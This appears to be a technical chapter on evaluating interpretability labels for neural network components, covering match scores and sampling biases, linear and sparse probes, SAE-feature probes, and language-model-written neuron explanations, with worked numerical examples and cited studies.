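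| Score | "contracts" | "legal text" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 0.910 |
| AUC, balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The component is inactive on nine out of ten legal passages, yet "legal text" has a higher AUC than "contracts". Those 9,000 passages are only 9% of the 99,000 inactive ones, so they lower the AUC of "legal text" by less than it gains from covering the 200 active passages that "contracts" misses.

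### Top-and-random sampling

Labelling 100,000 passages takes a lot of work, but a random sample of ten passages from the example would contain no active passages about 90% of the time. Many researchers therefore score labels on a mixture of highly active inputs and random ones, which is called top-and-random sampling.

In 2023, OpenAI's researchers scored their labels of GPT-2 neurons on a mix of text that strongly activated the neuron and random text. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give two reasons for this: neurons are seldom active, and many respond to several things, so there may be no simple label that fits the whole neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all, but describes random text alone as preferable when the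 sample is large enough.

However, the mixture changes the base rate. If we combine all 1,000 active passages from the worked example with 1,000 drawn at random from the full set, about 10 of the random passages will also be active. About 12 of the other 990 will be about contracts.

| | "contracts", all inputs | "contracts", mixture | "legal text", all inputs | "legal text", mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
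| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The component and labels are unchanged, but the correlation for "contracts" has risen from 0.56 to 0.80, and the apparent variance explained has risen from 31% to 64%. The number of contract passages that do not activate the component has fallen from 1,200 to 12, so the label's main fault has almost disappeared. The mixture has also reversed the ranking, making "legal text" look like the better label.

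Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If $\pi$ is the share of test inputs on which the component is active, $R$ is recall, and $f$ is the share of inactive inputs that have the property, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $R$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 1.2% in both cases. Only $\pi$ changes, from 1% in the full set to about 50% in the mixture.

This makes some published scores hard to interpret. Atkinson and Feucht report that the OpenAI researchers searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to label, and raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718. Both are top-and-random scores, so 0.718 does not mean that the labels explained half the variance on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that some of OpenAI's labels with very high top-and-random correlations had rather low F1 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute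 the discrepancy to the sampling.

When the inputs are tokens within longer passages, the mixture also allows a label to score well by identifying the right passages without identifying the right tokens in them. Chen examined 400 of OpenAI's neurons, for which GPT-4 had read each label and predicted the activation at every token. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.160. Assigning every token the true mean activation of its passage, without using the label, gave 0.288. Even predicting 1 for the five top passages and 0 for the rest gave 0.227.

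A label should get some credit for identifying the right passages, as Chen acknowledges. But the two kinds of success are different, and they can be separated exactly:

$$r = r_b\sqrt{v\,\hat v} + r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}.$$

The correlation between passage means is $r_b$, and the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, is $r_w$. The share of variance between passages is $v$ for the true activations and $\hat v$ for the predicted ones. On the same 400 neurons, a newer model, Jev, scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but only 0.010 of this gain came from within passages. Chen recommends reporting $r_w$ and the best score a rule can reach without reading the label.

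*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) still uses balanced samples. A model judges each SAE feature's label on four active passages and four inactive ones, and the score is the harmonic mean of the model's success rates on the two groups. On the full worked example, this formula would give 0.88 for "contracts" and 0.95 for "legal text". If the four inactive passages were chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance that none was about contracts, so the score would usually not reflect the low precision of the "contracts" label.

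EleutherAI, whose test used 50 active examples and 20 random inactive ones, similarly noted that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. A harder test uses inactive inputs that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores each description against random inactive passages and, separately, against inactive passages where a similar SAE feature is active. For the label "contracts", the second set might include passages about wills or leases. These difficult examples help expose labels that are too broad, but like the top examples, they are not typical of ordinary text, so precision measured on them is not an estimate of precision on ordinary text.

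A researcher can keep the efficiency of oversampling and correct the score afterwards. To do this, they weight each input by its probability under plain random sampling divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. In the example, each inactive passage in the mixture stands for 100 in the full set, so the 12 contract passages count as 1,200 again and the correlation returns to about 0.56. This estimate is noisy because it depends on about a dozen passages. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also tried sampling inputs roughly in proportion to the squared activation. This method needs no advance guess about where the property is present, and it did worse than sampling guided by SigLIP but far better than uniform sampling.

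*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices such as which corpus to use and which examples to draw change label scores more than the SAE's architecture does. Comparing two SAEs is therefore uninformative unless both went through the same procedure.

### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into a general test of match scores. They start with the right property for a neuron and damage its labels in one of two ways:

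- In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive label with probability 1/2, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until the property is about twice as common, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A usable score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scores on neurons from eight settings, covering image classifiers and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a property perfectly. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, they counted how often each one fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall this far over 90% of the time on average, in both tests and for both real and simulated neurons.

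| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
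| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | no |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | no |

The percentages are for the real neurons. Deleting labels at random does not change precision on average, so precision fell about half the time with missing labels. Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, fails both tests because most inputs neither activate a neuron nor have the property, and the ranks of these inputs largely determine the result.

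Only the top five of the 18 scores passed, and some were less consistent than others across settings. For the final layer of a network that recognises places, F1 and IoU fell with missing labels for only 57% of neurons, but they still passed because the pass mark applied to the average over settings. Correlation's result was at least 97% in every setting.

Low base rates explain most of the failures. For a neuron that matches a property perfectly, with both present on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, the expected changes are:

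| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $-1/2$ | $0$ |
| Precision | $0$ | $-1/2$ |
| F1 | $-1/3$ | $-1/3$ |
| IoU | $-1/2$ | $-1/2$ |
| Accuracy | $-\gamma/2$ | $-\gamma$ |
| Balanced accuracy | $-1/4$ | $-\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ |

If a property's labels exactly match a neuron that is active on one input in 1,000, doubling the number of positive labels by adding wrong ones lowers accuracy by 0.001 and balanced accuracy by 0.0005, because the wrong labels are a tiny share of the inactive inputs. Pearson correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71. Recall and precision each miss one kind of error at any base rate. Training makes SAE features active on few inputs, so accuracy and AUC are normally unreliable for them.

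Real mistakes may not be random. Replacing "pet" with "animal" adds bears and monkeys rather than arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related. Some percentages changed a lot. For example, balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons with real broader categories and for none with random labels. But every score stayed on the same side of the 90% line.

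They also argue that most familiar labelling mistakes fall into one of these two types. A label can be too narrow, naming only one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to, or too broad, such as "bird" for a neuron that responds only to birds in flight.

### Neurons with known roles

The sanity tests show whether a score changes when labels are damaged. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether the score can distinguish the right label from many wrong ones, using neurons whose roles are already known. For example, each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one of the classes the network was trained to recognise.

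One study used each match score to rank every pairing of a neuron with a label from highest to lowest. It then graded each match score by the AUPRC calculated over these pairs, which is 1 if all the correct pairs come before all the wrong ones and about 0 for random guessing. Averaged over ten settings, Pearson correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Recall got 0.67, top-and-random correlation 0.66 and Spearman correlation 0.09.

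How well a score does depends heavily on which wrong labels are available, which the averages don't show. A weak score can look good if none of the candidate labels is too broad. With the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes, recall got 0.999, because the classes hardly overlap and no label is a broader version of another. When Oikarinen and colleagues added broader categories, with neurons to match, recall dropped to 0.08 and top-and-random correlation dropped from 0.999 to 0.44, while ordinary correlation still got 0.94.

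AUPRC did slightly better than correlation in the ImageNet settings where SigLIP supplied the property labels, scoring 0.75 against 0.70 when the broader categories were included. Precision averaged 0.80, almost as high as F1, even though it fails a sanity test. Final-layer neurons may also be unusual, since training assigns each of them a meaning that people already have a word for. The ranking of the top metrics is therefore less certain than the warning about recall and top-and-random sampling.

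### Scores on generated inputs

When the prompts for generated inputs serve as labels, any unlabelled dogs among the other inputs count as negatives, which accidentally creates the same conditions as the missing-labels test.

Researchers who use generated inputs have mostly chosen scores that missing labels hardly affect. One is the mean activation difference, which is the average activation on inputs labelled with the property minus the average on the rest. If the property is "dog" and dogs are rare, a few unlabelled dogs among thousands of other pictures barely change the second average. This insensitivity also explains why tests on generated inputs favour properties that are too narrow.

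Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining sources. Huang and colleagues measured precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then calculated F1 from the two. This F1 is harder to interpret than an ordinary one because precision and recall are measured on different populations of inputs. A separate model could instead label every input, generated or existing, which would fill in the missing labels so that any score can be calculated.

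*From Input to Output* (2026) adds generated near misses. A language model reads the proposed description of an SAE feature and writes prompts that should activate the feature, along with closely related prompts that should not. If a neuron that responds to pets were labeled "dog", a prompt about a cat would be a near miss, and the neuron's response to it would show that the label is too narrow. This works only if the language model writes the right near misses.

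### Choosing a score

A good score must pass the sanity tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passed both and came second on neurons with known roles. But when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, its result on the known-roles test fell from about 0.9 to under 0.05. This shift has no functional importance, because the next layer can offset it by adjusting its own constants. Pearson correlation's result did not change, because it subtracts the mean first. No match score, however, shows what the network does with the component.

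For most purposes, the best choice is Pearson correlation on a random sample, or on an oversampled one with the weights corrected. It should be reported with the base rates of the component and the property, and with recall and precision, which show whether a low correlation comes from a label that is too narrow or too broad. F1 or IoU at a stated threshold is more relevant when the question is whether the component is on or off, for instance when somebody wants to use it as an alarm. AUPRC is a good second measure when a model supplies the property as a probability. If only the most active inputs have labels, the result is recall and should be reported as recall. An uncorrected score from a mix of the most active inputs and random ones should be compared only with scores from the same mix.

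## Reading a property from many components with a probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from many activations at once. It can predict a property accurately even when no single component matches that property well. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an example from a network trained on neutrino data. No individual SAE feature passed the validation tests for predicting the network's angular errors, but a linear classifier that used all 256 entries of the activation vector predicted them with an AUC of 0.925.

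In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found three neurons in one layer of a language model that all respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested. To see why, suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on some unrelated phrase that doesn't activate the other two. The sum is then 3 on "social security" and 2 on each unrelated phrase.

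### Fitting a linear probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on labelled inputs and record the activation vector $h(x)$ at one layer. For a longer text, take the vector at the last token or average over tokens.
2. Set some of the inputs aside for testing.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the rest, which means choosing weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h(x)+b)}}$$

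is close to the label $p(x)$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[p(x_i)\log \hat p(x_i) + (1-p(x_i))\log(1-\hat p(x_i))\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

where the last term discourages large weights.

4. Score $\hat p$ against the labels of the inputs set aside.

The fitted probe gives one number per input, $w^\top h(x)$, so it counts as a component.

Probes can work with very few positive examples if there are plenty of negative ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negatives, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positives, the gain nearly disappeared.

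### Why individual weights are hard to read

A component's weight depends on all the other components in the probe, unlike a correlation, which involves only one component and the property. The components with the largest weights therefore may not be the ones that represent the property, though researchers have picked out neurons this way since at least 2019.

Two simple probes make the difference explicit. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean activation vectors with and without the property, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the components vary together. The probes use the weights

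$$w_{\text{means}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad w_{\text{cov}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Dividing each entry of $w_{\text{means}}$ by its component's standard deviation gives a number proportional to that component's correlation with the property. Multiplying $w_{\text{means}}$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for correlations between components, which can change the weights greatly. Logistic regression also corrects for these correlations.

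In an invented example, two components are $a_1 = p + u$ and $a_2 = u$, where $p$ is the property and $u$ is noise unrelated to it. The difference $a_1 - a_2$ equals $p$ exactly, so the best probe gives the components equal and opposite weights. But $a_2$ is uncorrelated with the property. It is useful only because it measures the noise in $a_1$, so a label based on its large negative weight would be wrong.

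Duplicate components cause a different problem. If two components always have the same activation, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. The squared penalty above splits that sum equally, which can make each component look unimportant, while other training methods may assign it all to one component. Labelling the probe's output as a whole avoids both problems.

### Probes that learn the property themselves

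A probe's accuracy depends on both the activations and what the probe has learned from its labels. If the activations only preserve which word appears at each position, a powerful probe can still memorise that "table" is usually a noun, even if the network has computed nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

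Their remedy is a control task, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the property is whether a word is a noun. Half of all words are nouns, and a coin toss decides each word's control label. Of 1,000 test words in context, 900 also occurred in the training data.

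| Probe | Real labels correct | Control labels correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 940 | 650 | 0.29 |
| With a large hidden layer | 950 | 920 | 0.03 |
| Lookup table | 860 | 950 | −0.09 |

The lookup table stores each word's most common label and guesses for new words. On the control task it gets all 900 familiar words right and half of the other 100. On the real task it also misses 90 familiar words, such as "walk", used in their less common role. The second probe is slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it also memorises nearly as well as the lookup table, so its extra accuracy is little evidence about the network.

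Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern in ELMo, an early language model, when they predicted which of 45 parts of speech each word had. A linear probe got 97.2% of real labels and 71.2% of control labels right, a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not help.

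The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would make a probe more accurate there even if the second layer represented parts of speech just as well.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a control label never depends on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one control label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation and the task is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same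 paper suggested the opposite. Activations do carry word identity, so control accuracy partly depends on how easily a probe can read it. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to check for memorisation, but does not prove that it happened.

The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether copying those activations into another run (patching) will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average AUC gap of 0.28 on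 a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. Say that Alice has both and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the first few labels without a model, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each when there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

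$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m}\,\sum_{x\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(x)},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B_2,\dots,B_m$ are the later blocks, and $q_j(x)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $B_j$ gives to the true label of $x$. A label to which the probe gave probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one to which it gave 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. A probe that finds a simple rule early makes nearly all the later labels cheap, while one that has to memorise thousands of words keeps paying for new ones.

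Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Without any model, encoding the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take far more bits to encode. Accuracy gave this misleading ranking in eight of the ten probe designs tested, while description length never did. Description length also separated layers 1 and 2 consistently, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

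A second version of the method penalizes the probe's weights directly and prunes neurons that don't help enough to offset the penalty. At layer 1, the pruned probe for real labels kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for control labels. With either version, researchers don't have to choose the probe size by hand. The first is easier to adopt because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times on growing amounts of data.

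### Limiting the probe to a few components

A sparse probe uses at most $k$ components, so at most $k$ entries of $w$ are nonzero. This limit gives the probe little capacity to memorise and shows roughly where the property can be found. With $k=1$, fitting the probe means searching for the best single component.

Finding the best set of $k$ neurons is difficult, since a layer with 4,096 neurons contains over 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property. They then either solved for the best set among these exactly, which is feasible for small $k$, or trained a series of probes, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time. They tested over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

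If a probe's accuracy is poor at $k=1$ and high at $k=3$, the property may be spread over polysemantic neurons, as with "social security". But "athlete" could give the same result if separate neurons respond to different kinds of athlete. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the two explanations, because only one of the athlete neurons should be active for each person. A probe for "living female soccer player" is harder to interpret, because it could combine neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" even if nothing in the network represents the whole phrase.

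The result also depends on the negative examples. A probe trained to distinguish politicians from random words may select a neuron for people in general, while one trained to distinguish them from other people may select a neuron for politics. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

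Sparse probes can still miss duplicates. When two neurons carry the same information, the probe needs only one of them, so researchers who want to find all the relevant neurons have to remove the chosen ones and search again.

### Probes on SAE features

If SAE features correspond to meaningful properties, a probe should need only a few of them, and it might learn from less data or be less affected by wrong labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or logical entailment, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. To build each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic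 regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method on validation data and measured its test AUC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing by test score would have favoured the set with more methods. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes also did worse on average when some training labels were wrong and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

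One apparent success of SAE probes came from a weak baseline. Last-token SAE probes beat last-token raw probes on 2.2% of tasks, while SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the whole text beat them on 19.6%. The latter figure fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could also use the whole text, through learned weights on the tokens. Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens.

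Later comparisons mostly had similar results. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight text-classification datasets with two other language models. *SynthSAEBench* makes the comparison on artificial activations whose true features are known, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* on photographs.

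| Comparison | Measure | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, Pythia-70M | accuracy | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | accuracy | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| *SynthSAEBench*, best SAE | F1 | 0.974 | 0.88 |
| *A Geometric View*, best SAE | F1 | 0.998 | 0.897 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the gap. *SynthSAEBench* trained its raw probes only for the 4,096 most common features. *A Geometric View* measured the raw classifier's F1 of 0.998 on the classifier's own training images, and that classifier had more supervision than the SAE.

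Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the weakness to the directions that SAEs learn. On artificial data, replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best sparse code made little difference when they kept the SAE's directions. The same search worked almost perfectly with the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, a method that learned its directions together with this search slightly outperformed raw activations on six of the eight datasets.

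Raw activations are the better default for prediction, but many SAE features already come with readable labels, which can reveal what a probe relies on. In a task of telling ChatGPT's writing from a person's, a punctuation feature reached an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, by running it on other text and looking at where its output was highest. An SAE feature beat the ordinary probe on mislabeled grammar examples, perhaps because a single feature cannot easily fit the labeling mistakes.

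### When the inputs change

A probe's good score on held-out inputs from the source it was trained on is weak evidence that it will do well on other sources. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable. They scored each probe on how well it ranked answers by reliability, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for a probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

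| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Mix of other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the model's probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the model's own probability did better than the probe when the probe was trained on a different dataset. New probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the information was still present, but its relation to the activations had changed. Probes on the final layer usually did worse on a new dataset than probes on a middle layer, and this gap was much smaller when the training and test data matched.

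A probe can fail even when every concept keeps the same direction. In an invented example, three concepts add $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ to a two-number activation vector. A probe for the first concept is trained with the first and second concepts together, at $(1,1)$, as the only positive case, and the second and third together, at $(-1,0)$, as the only negative case. The line halfway between these points separates them. But the first and third concepts together give $(0,-1)$, which falls on the negative side, so the probe misses the first concept.

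More varied training data would fix this example, but not every case. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a concept can add a fixed direction to the activations and still be impossible to read with a linear probe. They estimate that reading a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, would take about 20,000 dimensions with linear probes, compared with the roughly 4,000 that many language models have, but only about 920 with a suitable nonlinear method.

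Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts failed on long ones. Ten suspicious tokens among 10,000 barely change the output of a probe that averages over tokens. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average made the probes much better at handling length, but they also needed varied training data to handle other changes.

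Other probes have held up better under new conditions. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for errors in tracking who has which obligation remained more informative than the model's own confidence on all six models tested, despite changes in the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) moved probes for harmful requests from a base model to two models derived from it. The probes kept a similar AUC even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35° (a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original). However, a decision threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

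Such failures often show that the probe was detecting something that only accompanied the property in its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for the truth of a statement failed on sentences containing "not", and therefore gives more weight to performance on new kinds of input than on familiar ones.

A probe that is selective and stays accurate across varied inputs is good evidence that a probe of that kind can decode the property from those activations. It does not show that the network uses the property. Showing that requires an intervention, and some probes succeed even on networks with random weights. A failed linear probe is even weaker evidence that the property is absent, because only a nonlinear probe may be able to read it.

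## Summaries written by a language model

A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought of and labelled in advance, but a language model can propose one. Researchers now use language models to label single components and to describe whole activation vectors. To label a component, the language model reads many texts together with the component's activation on each. An activation vector is the network's internal state at one token of one text. Labels are easier to check than these descriptions because anyone can test a label on new texts, while there is usually no independent record of what a single state contains.

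### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** Show GPT-4 passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short phrase that says what the neuron responds to.
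2. **Simulate.** Give a model the phrase and some other passages, without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at every token.
3. **Score.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

In an invented example, a neuron's activations on the words "The judge signed the order" are 0, 8, 1, 0 and 6. From the label "legal terms", the simulator predicts 0, 10, 2, 0 and 9, which have a correlation of 0.99 with the real activations. From the label "people", it predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which still gives 0.75. The score depends on both the label and the simulator, so a good label can get a low score if the simulator misinterprets it.

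About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. The method also did worse on larger models. When OpenAI announced the work, it suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. Stronger models wrote better labels than weaker ones, but people wrote better labels than GPT-4.

Two methods raised the scores. One was to ask GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, run them through the network and revise the label. The other was to search for directions that are easier to label than neurons. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this search starts by labeling a random direction. It then adjusts the direction so that its activations correlate better with the simulated ones, which are held fixed, and repeats the process with a new label. Part of the improvement therefore comes from fitting the direction to the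 label.

OpenAI cautioned that a neuron may respond to something people have no word for, and that the labels leave out the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help later layers predict a capital letter or count sentences.

### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 neurons drawn at random from those scoring at least 0.8. They measured precision on sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote using 20 words or phrases fitting each label. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the label.

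Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an average F1 of 0.56. Pairing the same labels with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so the labels carried information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to technology words, specifically Linux and robots, was inactive on "Ubuntu". Any activation above zero counted as active, and a stricter threshold would probably have raised recall and lowered precision.

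Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. The original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range. Still, a reader could not have used the score to pick out the most accurate labels. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the score's top-and-random sampling, because the five random passages used for each neuron seldom reveal that a label is too broad.

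Huang and colleagues tested whether a label fits a group of neurons better than it fits one. They trained a linear probe on the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the label under test, and F1 rose to 0.73. A probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so most of that performance did not depend on the labels.

For the audit, Huang and colleagues also had to decide what the labels meant. For example, English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. They decided that it did, and they excluded test sentences that remained ambiguous.

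### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) labels SAE features at a much larger scale and relies on tests that need less compute. In detection, a model is given the label and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI reports that detection needs fewer worked examples in the prompt than simulation does, and that smaller, faster models can give reliable scores.

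The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "shall", but only in contracts:

| Label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| contracts | mostly right | has to guess which words matter |
| the word "shall" | wrong about sermons that use "shall" | right |
| "shall" in contracts | right | right |

The second label scores well on fuzzing if all the marked passages come from texts where the feature is active, because every "shall" in those texts is in a contract. It scores badly on detection only if the inactive passages include a few sermons, which a random sample seldom will. Reporting both scores therefore doesn't remove the need for difficult inactive examples.

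### Agents that run their own tests

All these methods give the labelling model a fixed set of passages. An agent can instead write its own inputs, look at the results and decide what to try next. GPT-4 did something similar on a small scale in 2023, when it proposed counterexamples.

The tools in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also let an agent change activations. Suppose the agent wants to find out what part of a network represents when it processes "Italy". It writes pairs of prompts that name different countries and stop just before a word that depends on the country. It then copies the part's activation from one prompt into the other and checks which answer becomes more likely. If the answer shifts towards the country in the prompt the activation came from, that part carries the country's identity. If it doesn't, the part may carry something else, such as the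 structure of the sentence. The agent's instructions are to try several pairs and wordings.

This gives an agent evidence about a component's role that the 2023 labels lacked. But an agent that chooses its own tests may stop once it finds tests that its label passes, so the final label still needs to be scored on inputs the agent didn't choose.

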